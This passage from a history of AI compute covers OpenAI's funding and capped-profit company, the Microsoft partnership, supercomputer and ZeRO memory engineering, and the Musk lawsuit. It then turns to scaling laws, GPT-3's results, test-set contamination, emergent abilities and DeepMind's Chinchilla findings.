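In his July 2017 email to Musk, Ilya Sutskever argued that hardware limits which breakthroughs are possible, and asked to expand OpenAI's supply of GPUs from 600 to 5,000. He put the cost at no more than $12 million to buy them and $5 million to $6 million to run them for a year. But he expected spending to grow exponentially each year, and thought that OpenAI could ultimately build AGI with less than $10 billion of hardware.

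In a private journal entry from November 2017, Greg Brockman wrote that OpenAI needed at most $150 million for 2018, and that for the time being more money "wouldn't make us move faster". In the same entry, he wrote that Musk had told him donors would "run to the hills" when they saw the long-term figure of $10 billion. Musk's lawyers had quoted selected short passages from the journal in court, and OpenAI published its own selection of longer ones in *The truth Elon left out* (2026) to argue that the lawyers' passages meant something different in context.

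The founders had already agreed in the summer of 2017 that they would need a company that could take investment, but they could not agree on who would run it. Musk wanted a majority of the shares, initial control and the chief executive role, and the others refused in September. Musk then proposed that OpenAI become part of his car company, Tesla, which would have given it a budget of $1 billion immediately. In January 2018 they considered raising $10 billion through an initial coin offering, a sale of digital tokens to the public. Musk agreed at first, but by the end of the month everyone had lost interest. Musk left the board in February.

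Donations were also falling short. According to OpenAI, Musk gave the nonprofit under $45 million, and all its other donors together gave over $90 million (Fortune, 2024). Brockman told Musk in January 2018 that people were willing to donate but that there was a "very large appetite" to invest.

On 17 December 2018 Altman told Musk that he was working on a deal to move OpenAI's computing from Google to Microsoft, in addition to its own data centres. He thought OpenAI had enough money for about two years, even if it grew aggressively. Musk replied nine days later that several hundred million dollars would not be enough. "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it," he wrote, and he gave OpenAI no chance of mattering alongside DeepMind and Google without a dramatic change. OpenAI published these emails in 2024 to show that Musk had wanted it to raise huge sums, and it chose ones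 that suited its case. Even so, they show that OpenAI was not about to run out of money when it planned its new company, but was worried about falling behind Google.

### The capped-profit company

In March 2019, OpenAI announced a company, OpenAI LP, controlled by the original nonprofit. Investors and employees could earn a return from the company up to a limit, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. The limit for the first investors was 100 times what they put in. OpenAI negotiated a cap with each investor in advance and expected later investors to accept lower ones because they would be taking less risk.

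The nonprofit's board was meant to stop the investors from taking over. The company's first duty was to OpenAI's Charter, a statement of its aims, even if that meant investors lost everything. Only a minority of board members could hold a financial stake, and those members could not vote when the investors' interests might conflict with the mission. The first investors included Khosla Ventures and the charitable foundation of Reid Hoffman, who also sat on the board.

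A cap of 100 times the original investment matters only if the company becomes enormously successful. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, made this point four months later, when Microsoft was about to invest. She noted that the cap was larger than 90 per cent of public companies, and called it neither "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". OpenAI could answer that it expected to create value worth far more than the caps and that, if this forecast was right, most of the value would go to the nonprofit.

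Besides paying for chips, the company let OpenAI offer shares to compete with Google's salaries. In January 2018 Brockman had told Musk that OpenAI was losing recruits almost entirely over pay.

### Why Microsoft changed its mind

Scott had dismissed OpenAI as a GPU customer in January 2018, but by June 2019 he wanted Microsoft to invest. His reasons are in *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019), an email exchange of 12 June that became public, with long passages blacked out, in the US government's antitrust case against Google. Google probably introduced it, since the exhibit number starts with DX, the usual prefix for a defendant's exhibits. Google would have had its own reasons for showing that a competitor had fallen behind through lack of effort, but at least Musk and OpenAI did not choose the exhibit.

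Scott had paid little attention while OpenAI, DeepMind and Google were competing over what he called game-playing stunts. He now thought that had been a mistake, because they had used the infrastructure built for games to train language models that Microsoft could not easily copy. For example, Google had published the design of BERT-large, the bigger version of its gap-filling language model, yet Microsoft took about six months to train its own because its infrastructure "wasn't up to the task". Google had already had the model for at least six months before that, so by the time Microsoft could train the 340-million-parameter network, Google had had a year to put BERT into its products and start on larger models. Scott reported that one measure of how well Google Search answered questions had just risen by ten percentage points because of models like BERT. He thought Microsoft was several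 years behind in the scale of its machine learning.

Microsoft lacked systems that let many chips work on one model, and people experienced in using them. A shortage of chips cannot explain the delay, because Microsoft owned one of the world's largest clouds. A successful training run would have cost less than $10,000, based on 2019 cloud prices and the estimates of BERT's training compute given earlier. Scott noted that Microsoft's core deep learning teams were very small and would still have to learn how to scale up after getting more resources. OpenAI's experience of running huge experiments on other companies' machines was now worth buying.

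Nadella forwarded the email to Hood as an explanation of "why I want us to do this". Microsoft's co-founder Bill Gates, who had also received it, was less convinced. According to Nadella's deposition, Gates wanted Microsoft to develop its own AI instead of betting so much on another company. Nadella said that he and Scott had decided to invest because they found OpenAI's work on transformers and large language models more promising than the alternatives.

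Gates's objection was reasonable given what was known in 2019. Nadella testified in May 2026 that the investment was a "one-way door", GeekWire reports. Microsoft could not afford to build two supercomputers, one for itself and one for OpenAI, so its own teams would go without one, and it would depend on OpenAI for much of its core technology. In April 2022, as he prepared to invest another $10 billion, Nadella still worried that Microsoft might become the next IBM. IBM had let Microsoft supply the software for its personal computers and lost control of the market.

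Hood doubted the cap, but she wrote in an email that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would earn far more from selling it Azure services than from any capped return on the investment. Scott told the court in 2026 that Microsoft had invested without expecting profits, according to KTVU's *Live updates* from the trial. Hood's email suggests that this was true, at most, of the shares and not of the Azure sales.

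### The deal of July 2019

Microsoft and OpenAI announced the agreement on 22 July 2019. Microsoft would invest $1 billion, and the two companies would build what Microsoft (2019) called a computing platform "of unprecedented scale" in Azure. OpenAI would move its work to Azure and use no other cloud provider. According to court documents reported by GeekWire, Microsoft also had the option to invest a second $1 billion.

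OpenAI (2019) announced that it planned to cover its costs by licensing some of its technology, with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling it. It chose this over the more obvious option of building a product, which would have meant changing its focus. The deal gave OpenAI money and computers without requiring it to run a business, and it gave Microsoft the access to OpenAI's technology that it had lacked in 2017.

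Microsoft also gained an effective veto over some of OpenAI's decisions, which neither announcement mentioned. The partnership agreement required certain "Major Decisions" to be approved by investors who had contributed more than half of the money. These included changes to the company's structure, payments to partners, and any merger or closure. Microsoft had contributed 85 per cent, which implies that all the other investors together had put in only about $176 million. Microsoft had no seat on the board and could not make OpenAI do anything, but it could block changes to the terms on which it had invested.

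OpenAI soon turned to products. Microsoft invested up to another $2 billion in 2021, and the two companies then began to discuss an investment of as much as $10 billion. Mira Murati, then an OpenAI vice president, wrote in her notes that $100 million in revenue was the goal people at the company mentioned most in 2022. Altman had told employees that Nadella and Scott considered this necessary to justify the next investment. Murati confirmed in a deposition that Altman had linked the target to Microsoft's continued support. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and began charging for it in February 2023.

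Microsoft's $1 billion investment in 2019 meant that OpenAI didn't need a product right away, but licensing alone could not pay for training on the scale OpenAI wanted. By January 2023, Microsoft's president was projecting a return of $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion.

### What an AI supercomputer needs

In May 2020, Microsoft announced the supercomputer it had built for OpenAI. According to Microsoft, the machine had 10,000 GPUs and more than 285,000 processor cores, and ranked among the five most powerful publicly disclosed supercomputers. Microsoft had designed it to train OpenAI's models, and only OpenAI could use it.

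If the GPUs were Nvidia V100s, the kind on which OpenAI trained GPT-3 that year, and sustained the speed that researchers later reported for GPT-3, the machine delivered about 246 petaflop/s and could have repeated the training of the largest T5 model in two days. But 10,000 GPUs rented from an ordinary cloud could not have done this, because such a cloud serves customers whose jobs are mostly unrelated.

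The first difference is the connections between machines. Under data parallelism, the chips have to average their results after every step. For a model the size of GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters and two bytes for each, the results fill 3 gigabytes. The usual method of averaging sends about twice that, or 48 gigabits, out of every server. OpenAI's machine had a connection of 400 gigabits per second for each GPU server, which could send this in 0.12 seconds. A connection of 10 gigabits per second would need 4.8 seconds. Over 300,000 steps, the length of Nvidia's largest Megatron run, these exchanges would take 10 hours on the fast network and nearly 17 days on the slow one. In practice the chips can calculate during part of that time, but not enough to make up for a network 40 times slower.

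Reliability is also harder to achieve. A website can lose one server and carry on, because the others do the same job. The OpenAI engineer in Datadog's recording said that training machines are more like databases, since each holds part of the work in progress and is hard to replace. One cloud provider interrupted its GPU machines for maintenance, officially about once every four weeks but in practice more often. In runs with enough machines, these interruptions sometimes forced training to restart so often that it made no progress. OpenAI therefore checked each machine before using it and rejected any due for maintenance within the hour. Kubernetes, a popular program for managing large groups of servers, had also needed considerable adjustment when OpenAI reached about 2,500 machines, so the company wrote Rapid.

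Google had been designing chips, networks and software together for years. When it trained T5 on its TPU pods, the chips' utilisation was nearly twice that of the GPUs that trained GPT-3. Scott wrote in his email that this kind of ambition had led Google, DeepMind and OpenAI to improve data centres, chips, networks, compilers, programming tools and the mathematical methods for adjusting a neural network's parameters. Several of these improvements are algorithmic innovations by the definition used here, so a laboratory that bought an AI supercomputer was paying for ideas as well as hardware.

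### ZeRO and the problem of memory

Memory also limited what a large machine could do. Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues at Microsoft noted in *ZeRO* (2019) that GPT-2's parameters take up only 3 gigabytes, but nobody could train the model on a single 32-gigabyte GPU using standard software.

They worked out where the memory went. With the popular Adam method, training needs 16 bytes for each parameter:

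- 2 bytes for the parameter itself
- 2 for the gradient, which shows how to adjust it
- 4 for a more precise copy of the parameter, so that small adjustments do not get lost in rounding
- 4 for a running average of past gradients
- 4 for a running measure of how much those gradients vary

For GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters, that comes to 24 gigabytes. The intermediate results of each layer take another 60 gigabytes if the GPU processes 32 passages at a time. Recalculating most of these results when needed, instead of storing them, cuts this to about 8 gigabytes but requires a third more computation. Temporary storage can add 6 gigabytes. The total is then 38 gigabytes, still too much for the GPU.

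Ordinary data parallelism doesn't help, because every GPU stores all 16 bytes for every parameter, so 64 GPUs hold 64 copies of the same information. ZeRO (Zero Redundancy Optimizer) divides this information among the GPUs. Each GPU still runs its own examples through the whole network but updates only its own share of the parameters, so it needs the last three items on the list for that share alone. It then sends the updated values to the other GPUs. The GPUs can divide the gradients in the same way. In the most thorough version, they also divide the parameters, fetching each layer's values from one another just before they need them and deleting them afterwards.

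Rajbhandari and colleagues give the example of a model with 7.5 billion parameters on 64 GPUs. Their formulas produce these results:

| What the GPUs divide | Memory per GPU (gigabytes) | Data exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary data parallelism) | 120 | Standard |
| Precise copies and running averages | 31.4 | Standard |
| Gradients as well | 16.6 | Standard |
| Parameters as well | 1.9 | 50 per cent more |

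The first two stages cost nothing in extra communication, which explains why they were so attractive.

Nvidia's method for Megatron, in which several GPUs share the calculations within each layer, requires the GPUs to exchange data far more often. It works well within a server, where the links are fastest, but badly between servers. When Rajbhandari and colleagues used it to spread a 40-billion-parameter model across two servers, each GPU ran at less than 5 per cent of its top speed. They then combined the first two stages of ZeRO with Nvidia's method, which they used only within servers. On 400 GPUs, a 100-billion-parameter model ran at more than 15 petaflop/s. Megatron's largest run had reached about the same speed with 512 GPUs and a model one twelfth the size.

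Less than a year after Scott's email, Microsoft used ZeRO to train Turing-NLG, a language model with 17 billion parameters, the largest made public by early 2020. The company was no longer years behind in training large models. It also released the software for anyone to use, which let researchers train models of up to 13 billion parameters without rewriting them to split the layers.

ZeRO's inventors calculated that a model with a trillion parameters would fit in the memory of 1,024 GPUs, but that training it on them might take more than a year. They could not make up for the missing compute with a better method, though ZeRO did make it worthwhile to buy more.

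### Google, DeepMind and the universities

In his email of July 2017, Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's AI groups, had around 100,000 GPUs and Facebook's laboratory 15,000 to 20,000, while OpenAI had 600. DeepMind, which Google owned, had used 5,000 of Google Brain's GPUs for AlphaGo. These were outsiders' estimates, and Sutskever was asking for more money, so the true gap may have been smaller, though it would still have been large if he had been wrong by a factor of ten.

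Google could act on the belief that compute mattered without a new legal structure, because it designed the chips, ran the data centres and owned the products that benefited. If BERT improved Google Search, that helped to pay for the hardware. Google's researchers still had limited computing. Sutskever had heard that heavy use by Google Brain reduced everyone's allowance at DeepMind. But DeepMind could plan AlphaStar and MuZero without first finding an investor.

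Universities had no comparable source of computing, which became a serious handicap once researchers could spread one experiment over hundreds of GPUs. OpenAI, which was itself planning to spend billions, asked policymakers in its analysis of computing trends to consider giving more money to academic AI research because some of it was becoming so expensive.

The change had already begun to affect who published AI research. *The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) analysed 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences, using the non-AI conferences to estimate how many papers each group would have published at AI conferences without the sudden rise of deep learning in 2012. Compared with that estimate, each AI conference had 44 more papers a year from large technology firms and 40 more from the world's top 50 universities. Universities ranked 201st to 300th published 14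 fewer, and those ranked 301st to 500th published 5 fewer.

Ahmed and Wahed attribute the widening gap partly to unequal access to computing power, which they call the "compute divide", and support a national research cloud, a shared computing service funded by the government. Their figures complicate this explanation, because the top universities also lacked large-scale computing yet gained almost as much as the firms. Many of these universities' papers were written with companies, which may have supplied the computing. The top universities could also attract the few people who knew how to make deep learning work. Companies hired 180 professors away from North American universities between 2004 and 2018. More computing would have helped the other universities, but probably not enough to close the gap.

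For the largest models, the lack of computing is a better explanation. Teams made up entirely of industry researchers trained about 81 per cent of large-scale models in 2022, according to *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024). Even a project with access to the supercomputers at Oak Ridge, an American national laboratory, used less than 1 per cent of the compute used for industry's largest model. Enough public money can narrow the gap. According to the same paper, the divide may be smaller in China, where government-sponsored laboratories such as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence receive far more support for training large models.

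### The lawsuit, and whether OpenAI needed a company

Musk sued in 2024. His lawyers argued that Altman and Brockman had turned a charity he had helped fund into a business that enriched the two men, their investors and Microsoft. They said that after 2019 OpenAI had moved its staff and inventions into the business and left the nonprofit as a shell. Nadella strengthened this argument when he testified that he knew of no full-time employees at the nonprofit before March 2026, nor of any grants or research it had produced. Scott had foreseen the complaint in March 2018, when he heard that OpenAI was planning a commercial arm and wondered in an email to Nadella whether its big donors knew.

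OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk had attached no conditions to his donations and had wanted a for-profit company himself, as long as he controlled it. They said that OpenAI had to restructure to afford to compete with DeepMind, and that the restructuring had greatly benefited the nonprofit, whose assets they valued at about $200 billion by the time of the trial.

On 18 May 2026 an advisory jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed and dismissed the case, as Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports. According to The Decoder (2026), the verdict form shows that the jury answered only the questions about time limits. The verdict therefore supports neither OpenAI's account of why it needed the company nor Musk's. Musk said he would appeal.

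The evidence that emerged from the case is more useful, and it favours OpenAI on donations. The nonprofit raised roughly $135 million in total from its donors, less than Brockman thought it might need for 2018 alone. At the trial, Musk's lawyer pointed out to Altman that Stanford University had raised more than $3 billion in a year. But Stanford has wealthy graduates from more than a century of classes, and OpenAI was three years old when it made its plans. Musk, one of the world's richest people, had told Brockman in 2017 that nobody would donate that much.

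Discounted computing could not have filled the gap. Microsoft accepted an expected loss of $15 million for publicity in 2016, but refused a loss of $150 million in 2017. It agreed to pay only when it could get technology, a customer and a share of the returns.

Musk testified that a for-profit arm was acceptable as long as it served the nonprofit, and that Microsoft's investments in 2019 ($1 billion) and 2021 had not broken any promise, according to KTVU. In his view, the breach came with the $10 billion deal of 2023. So both sides accepted that OpenAI could take outside investment to pay for computing.

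The price of GPUs did not require OpenAI to accept these particular terms, such as a limit of 100 times rather than 20, a single cloud provider and a veto for one investor. OpenAI negotiated them when few companies could supply what it wanted. Its alternatives all had obvious drawbacks. Joining Tesla would have brought money at once but handed control to Musk. Brockman had imagined OpenAI eventually becoming a government project, though he wrote two question marks in place of a date. OpenAI could also have grown more slowly, since Altman believed in December 2018 that it had enough money for two years. It rejected that option because it wanted to be among the first to build AGI, and compute was expensive mainly relative to that goal.

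In December 2024, OpenAI announced that it would replace the capped-profit company it had created in 2019. A large investment led by the Japanese company SoftBank depended on its doing so by the end of 2025, but Microsoft could veto the change. The agreement that closed in October 2025 removed the caps on Microsoft's returns and gave it 27 per cent of the new company. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new cloud business, and OpenAI promised to buy $250 billion of Azure services. GeekWire describes the nonprofit as a minority shareholder in a company it once controlled, whereas OpenAI maintains that the nonprofit is still in control. Six days after the deal closed, OpenAI signed a seven-year, $38 billion computing contract with Amazon, which had supplied OpenAI's first $50 million of computing at a discount.

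## Scaling laws and GPT-3, 2020 to 2022

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI's main evidence that language models would keep improving with size was a comparison of four models, the largest of them GPT-2. In January 2020, its researchers published much stronger evidence in the form of formulas that predict a language model's error from its size and the amounts of training text and compute. OpenAI tested the formulas that May with GPT-3, which took on the order of a hundred times as much compute as GPT-2. In 2022, DeepMind found that laboratories following these formulas had been using their compute inefficiently, training models that were too large on too little text.

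### Predictable error curves

The formulas are power laws, in which the error falls by a fixed percentage each time some quantity, such as the amount of training data, grows by a fixed factor. On a graph with logarithmic scales, a power law is a straight line, and its exponent gives the steepness. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) reports such lines for error against training data in every field it tested. Better network designs lowered the line but did not make it steeper. Lowering the line has the same effect as multiplying the training data by a fixed factor, whereas making it steeper would have the effect of a factor that grows with the amount of data.

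Developers could learn from this that a power law existed, but not how well a particular model would perform. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) criticized this limitation and proposed a single formula covering both model size and data. *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021), which describes the same work, reports that the formula fitted a wide range of image and language tasks and extrapolated well.

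### OpenAI's scaling laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) studied transformers that predict the next token in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, using 22 million to 23 billion tokens from an enlarged version of GPT-2's WebText. They also varied the shape of the networks, the length of the passages and the batch size. Their parameter counts leave out the tables that turn tokens into lists of numbers, because the trends were cleaner without them.

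They measured each model's loss, the quantity that training reduces. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, averaged over every token in the test text. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in 20 has a loss of 3.0. Perplexity, the measure used for GPT-2, is e raised to the power of the loss.

With N for parameters, D for tokens of training text and C for compute in petaflop/s-days, the results were

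L = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076

L = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095

L = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050

Each formula holds when the other two quantities do not limit performance. The compute formula also assumes that the developer chooses the best model size for the budget and uses small batches, which waste the least compute.

Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.050, or 0.89, a reduction of 11 per cent. The formula gives these values:

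| Compute (petaflop/s-days) | Loss | Perplexity per token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.66 | 14.3 |
| 10 | 2.37 | 10.7 |
| 100 | 2.11 | 8.3 |
| 1,000 | 1.88 | 6.6 |

Halving the loss would take about a million times (2^20) as much compute. Garfinkel had argued a year earlier that each doubling of compute must be producing rather little progress, and on this measure a doubling reduces the loss by 3.4 per cent. OpenAI could now offer its funders a small but predictable return. Kaplan and colleagues found no sign of a departure from the trend at the largest sizes they tried.

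The shape of the network had little effect on the loss, within wide limits. A model with 6 very wide layers had a loss within 3 per cent of that of a model with GPT-2's 48 narrower layers. Using a transformer did matter, because recurrent networks predicted the first tokens of a passage equally well but did worse on later ones. Kaplan and colleagues did not vary the training task, which had made a large difference to T5.

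Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how to divide a growing compute budget between model size and training text. The best model size rose as C^0.73, where C is compute, and the amount of text as C^0.27, so ten times the compute should go into a model 5.4 times as large, trained on only 1.9 times as much text. Developers usually trained a model until it had almost stopped improving, but Kaplan and colleagues calculated that a model 2.7 times as large, stopped much earlier, would reach the same loss with 65 per cent less compute. They concluded that "big models may be more important than big data."

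This advice suited a laboratory with an AI supercomputer. The recommended number of training steps barely grew as compute increased, so most of the extra compute could go into larger layers and larger batches, which many chips can process in parallel.

Kaplan and colleagues knew that the formulas could not hold forever, because no model can predict text perfectly. The formulas also eventually contradict each other, because the amount of training text grows so slowly that the compute formula predicts a lower loss than the data formula allows. This happens at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days of compute, although that figure could be ten times too high or too low. No one had a theory of why the laws held, which made it hard to judge when to trust them.

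### GPT-3

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, kept GPT-2's design with one change to the network: in alternate layers, each token attends mainly to its neighbours, which saves computation. The model had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2, and could read passages twice as long. By OpenAI's usual count, training takes six operations per parameter for every token:

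174.6 billion × 300 billion × 6 ≈ 3.14 × 10^23 operations

Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of compute, compared with tens for GPT-2. It would have cost about $8.8 million at the 2019 cloud price of a V100 and the speed that OpenAI achieved.

The training text also changed between GPT-2 and GPT-3, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of compute. Most of GPT-3's text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which OpenAI cut from 45 terabytes to 570 gigabytes by keeping pages that resembled its higher-quality collections. Comparing the GPT-3 models with each other is a fairer test, because OpenAI trained eight of them, from 125 million parameters upwards, on 300 billion tokens each. The loss followed the power law over two more orders of magnitude of compute, with at most a slight bend.

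OpenAI tested GPT-3 without fine-tuning. In a few-shot test, the prompt contains some solved examples, usually 10 to 100, followed by a new problem, and the model continues the text. Its parameters do not change. Most of the best earlier results in this table come from models that their developers had fine-tuned for the task:

| Test | GPT-3, no examples | GPT-3, few-shot | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|
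| LAMBADA, last word of a passage (%) | 76.2 | 86.4 | 68.0 |
| TriviaQA, general knowledge (%) | 64.3 | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 21.2 | 39.2 | 35.0 |
| Natural Questions, search queries (%) | 14.6 | 29.9 | 44.5 |
| RACE, high-school reading questions (%) | 45.5 | 46.8 | 90.0 |
| QuAC, questions in a dialogue (overlap with the right answer) | 41.5 | 44.3 | 74.4 |

Brown and colleagues doubted that 35.0 was really the best that a specialised French translator could do. Even so, GPT-2 had managed only 11.5.

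Sceptics of scaling had pointed to results on the LAMBADA benchmark. Microsoft's 17-billion-parameter Turing-NLG had scored only 1.5 points higher than Nvidia's 8-billion-parameter Megatron, and one group of researchers had concluded that further expansion was not the way forward. GPT-3 scored eight points higher than Turing-NLG without examples. Including a few examples in the prompt added another ten points, because they make clear that the answer is a single word that ends the passage. The same format lowered the smallest model's score by almost 20 points, so this new technique required no further training but only worked on a model that was already large.

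GPT-3 did badly on some tasks that involve comparing two pieces of text. It scored 49.4 per cent, no better than chance, when asked whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, and the researchers tried other wordings without success. On ANLI, a deliberately difficult test of whether one sentence implies another, every smaller model scored no better than chance and GPT-3 did only a little better. GPT-3 and the smaller models also could not spell words backwards.

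Brown and colleagues suspected that GPT-3's design was partly to blame, because the model processes text only from left to right, while BERT and T5 can use context from both directions. They had left out most of the algorithmic advances of the previous two years to keep the experiment simple, and thought that adding them would help. They also expected that scaling up text prediction alone would eventually reach a limit, and suggested training on human preferences, using reinforcement learning and adding images to get past it. These views are close to OpenAI's 2019 position that compute works "in addition to" new ideas.

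*Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that researchers who met that autumn to discuss GPT-3 found it remarkable that its abilities emerged merely from a larger model and more data. One of them compared the work to a particle accelerator experiment because it required so many kinds of specialist. Sutskever had used the same comparison in 2017 to make a different point.

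### Test questions in the training text

When a model is trained on much of the web, its training text may include the answers to its tests. OpenAI tried to remove passages that overlapped with the tests before training GPT-3, but a bug left many of them in, and retraining the model would have cost too much. Brown and colleagues instead made a clean version of each test by removing any example that shared a run of words, usually 13, with the training text. They then compared the model's scores on the clean and full versions.

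For a quarter of the tests, this procedure flagged more than half of the examples, but removing them hardly changed most scores. The LAMBADA score fell from 86.4 to 86.0 per cent. Often the training text contained the passage a question was about, but not the question or its answer. The researchers marked the results on Winograd and PIQA as doubtful. Winograd is a test of what pronouns refer to, and 132 of its 273 examples had been in the training text. PIQA is a test of everyday physics, and its clean score was three points lower. They dropped several of the tests GPT-2 was known for, including WikiText-103 and the children's book test, because the training text included nearly all of their contents.

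"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" acknowledges that the clean examples in this check may happen to be easier, which could hide the benefit of having seen the others in training. But larger models can memorise more, and the small models' scores shifted by about as much as GPT-3's, which is evidence against this.

### Why a lower loss does not say what a model can do

GPT-3 added three-digit numbers correctly 80 per cent of the time. The next largest model, with 13 billion parameters, did so less than 10 per cent of the time, although the loss fell smoothly between the two model sizes. Memorisation probably doesn't explain GPT-3's accuracy, since only 17 of the 2,000 sums appeared in the training text.

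The loss is an average over all kinds of text, and very little of that text is arithmetic, so a model could become much better at arithmetic with almost no effect on the loss. Kaplan and colleagues had warned of this, comparing the loss to economic growth, which can be steady without showing which inventions are behind it. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) argues that the combination of predictable gains and unpredictable abilities is awkward for society, because the gains encourage companies to build such models while the abilities make the consequences hard to foresee.

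Later researchers disagreed about whether the jumps are real. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) recounts that Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo called them a mirage produced by the choice of measure. Counting only perfect answers can make steady improvement look sudden. If an answer is five tokens long and the model's chance of getting each token right rises steadily from 50 to 70 to 90 per cent, its chance of getting all five right rises from 3 to 17 to 59 per cent.

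This cannot be the whole explanation. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) reports three tasks on which the jump remained even when the researchers gave partial credit. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) objects to some of the smoother measures because a model can assign the right option a higher probability without getting better at distinguishing it from the wrong ones.

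Whichever side is right, useful abilities remained hard to predict. A program that gets one sum in ten right is useless to a customer, who needs fully correct answers. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, still describes such abilities as hard to foresee by extrapolating from smaller models. In 2020, OpenAI could forecast GPT-3's loss but not which products the model would make possible.

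### Chinchilla

Other laboratories followed OpenAI's advice and made their models larger without training them on more text. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and Megatron-Turing NLG, from Nvidia and Microsoft, had 530 billion, but both were trained on about as many tokens as GPT-3.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, at DeepMind, went back to the question of how to divide a budget. They trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and estimated the best division by three methods:

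- They trained models of various sizes for four different lengths of time each, and noted which one had the lowest loss at every level of compute.
- They fixed nine compute budgets and tried a range of model sizes within each. The loss was high for models that were too small or too large, with a clear minimum between them.
- They fitted a formula to all the results.

Under the first method, the best model size and the best amount of training text both grow as C^0.50, where C is the training compute. The other two methods gave exponents of 0.49 and 0.46 for model size, compared with 0.73 from Kaplan and colleagues. Ten times the compute should therefore go into a model about three times as large, trained on about three times as much text.

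The fitted formula shows why:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The first term is the unpredictability of text itself, which no model can remove. The second and third are the penalties for too few parameters and too little training text. For Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, these penalties come to 0.05 and 0.25. Most of its avoidable error therefore came from a shortage of text, and a larger model trained on the same text would barely have helped.

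DeepMind tested this by spending Gopher's budget again, about 6,700 petaflop/s-days, on a model called Chinchilla with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. (Multiplying parameters by tokens by six makes Chinchilla's run about 17 per cent larger, but that rule is only approximate.) The formula puts its penalties at 0.08 and 0.16, so the total falls from 1.99 to 1.94. In this table, MMLU is a set of exam questions in 57 subjects and BIG-bench is a large collection of varied tasks:

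| | GPT-3 | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (billions) | 175 | 280 | 70 |
| Training tokens (billions) | 300 | 300 | 1,400 |
| MMLU (%) | 43.9 | 60.0 | 67.6 |
| BIG-bench (%) | not reported | 54.4 | 65.1 |
| LAMBADA, no examples (%) | 76.2 | 74.5 | 77.4 |

Chinchilla beat Gopher in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and did worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic. It also took about a quarter as much compute to run, since it had a quarter as many parameters.

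Some of the improvement had other causes. Chinchilla used a newer rule for adjusting its parameters and stored them more precisely, and in a smaller experiment those changes alone helped. DeepMind also had only two large runs to compare. A test at 10^21 operations provides cleaner evidence because the researchers used the same batch size and step size for both models. The model with 2.8 billion parameters, the size Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, ended with a lower loss than the one with 4.7 billion, the size that followed from the earlier law.

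The exact numbers are less certain than the conclusion. The fitted formula gives 40 billion parameters as the best model size for Gopher's compute budget, while the first method gives 67 billion. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, disputes the formula's coefficients and the margins of error DeepMind reported for them.

### Why the two laws differed

Training programs usually shrink the size of each step as a run goes on, so that the model settles by the planned end. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule, about 131 billion tokens long, for most of their models, and treated the loss partway through as the result of a shorter run. A model at that stage is still taking large steps, so its loss is higher than if the run had been planned to end there. Small computing budgets call for short runs, which therefore looked worse than they were. This made the best model for a small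 budget seem smaller than it was, and the best size seem to grow faster with the budget than it does. Hoffmann and colleagues gave this as one reason Kaplan and colleagues had overestimated that growth. They also found that the trend bends slightly, so extrapolating from very small models, as Kaplan and colleagues had largely done, overestimates the best model size.

Others found further causes in details that had seemed harmless. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) reproduced something close to the 2020 law by copying the original batch size and learning-rate schedule and leaving the network's last layer out of the parameter count. The schedule began with a warm-up of 1.6 billion tokens, during which the training steps gradually grew larger. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 100 million parameters needs only about 2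 billion tokens, so the warm-up would take up most of its training.

Leaving out the token tables had a similar effect. They hold about 39 million of the 125 million parameters in the smallest GPT-3 model but less than 0.5 per cent of those in the largest, so a count that omits them grows faster than the model's true size. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) finds that OpenAI's form of the law fits better when the compute calculation excludes the tables, and DeepMind's fits better when it includes them.

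The same paper compares the exponents for loss against compute, which are 0.057 in OpenAI's simplest fit and 0.155 to 0.178 in DeepMind's. Much of that gap is only apparent, because OpenAI's exponent describes the whole loss, while DeepMind's describes the part above the floor of 1.69. Ten times the compute removes about 30 per cent of that part. For a model like Chinchilla, this would lower the total loss by only about 4 per cent, less than the 11 per cent predicted by the 2020 law. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sensibly concludes that a scaling law is a local description of some experiments, not a universal theorem.

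### Knowing how to spend compute

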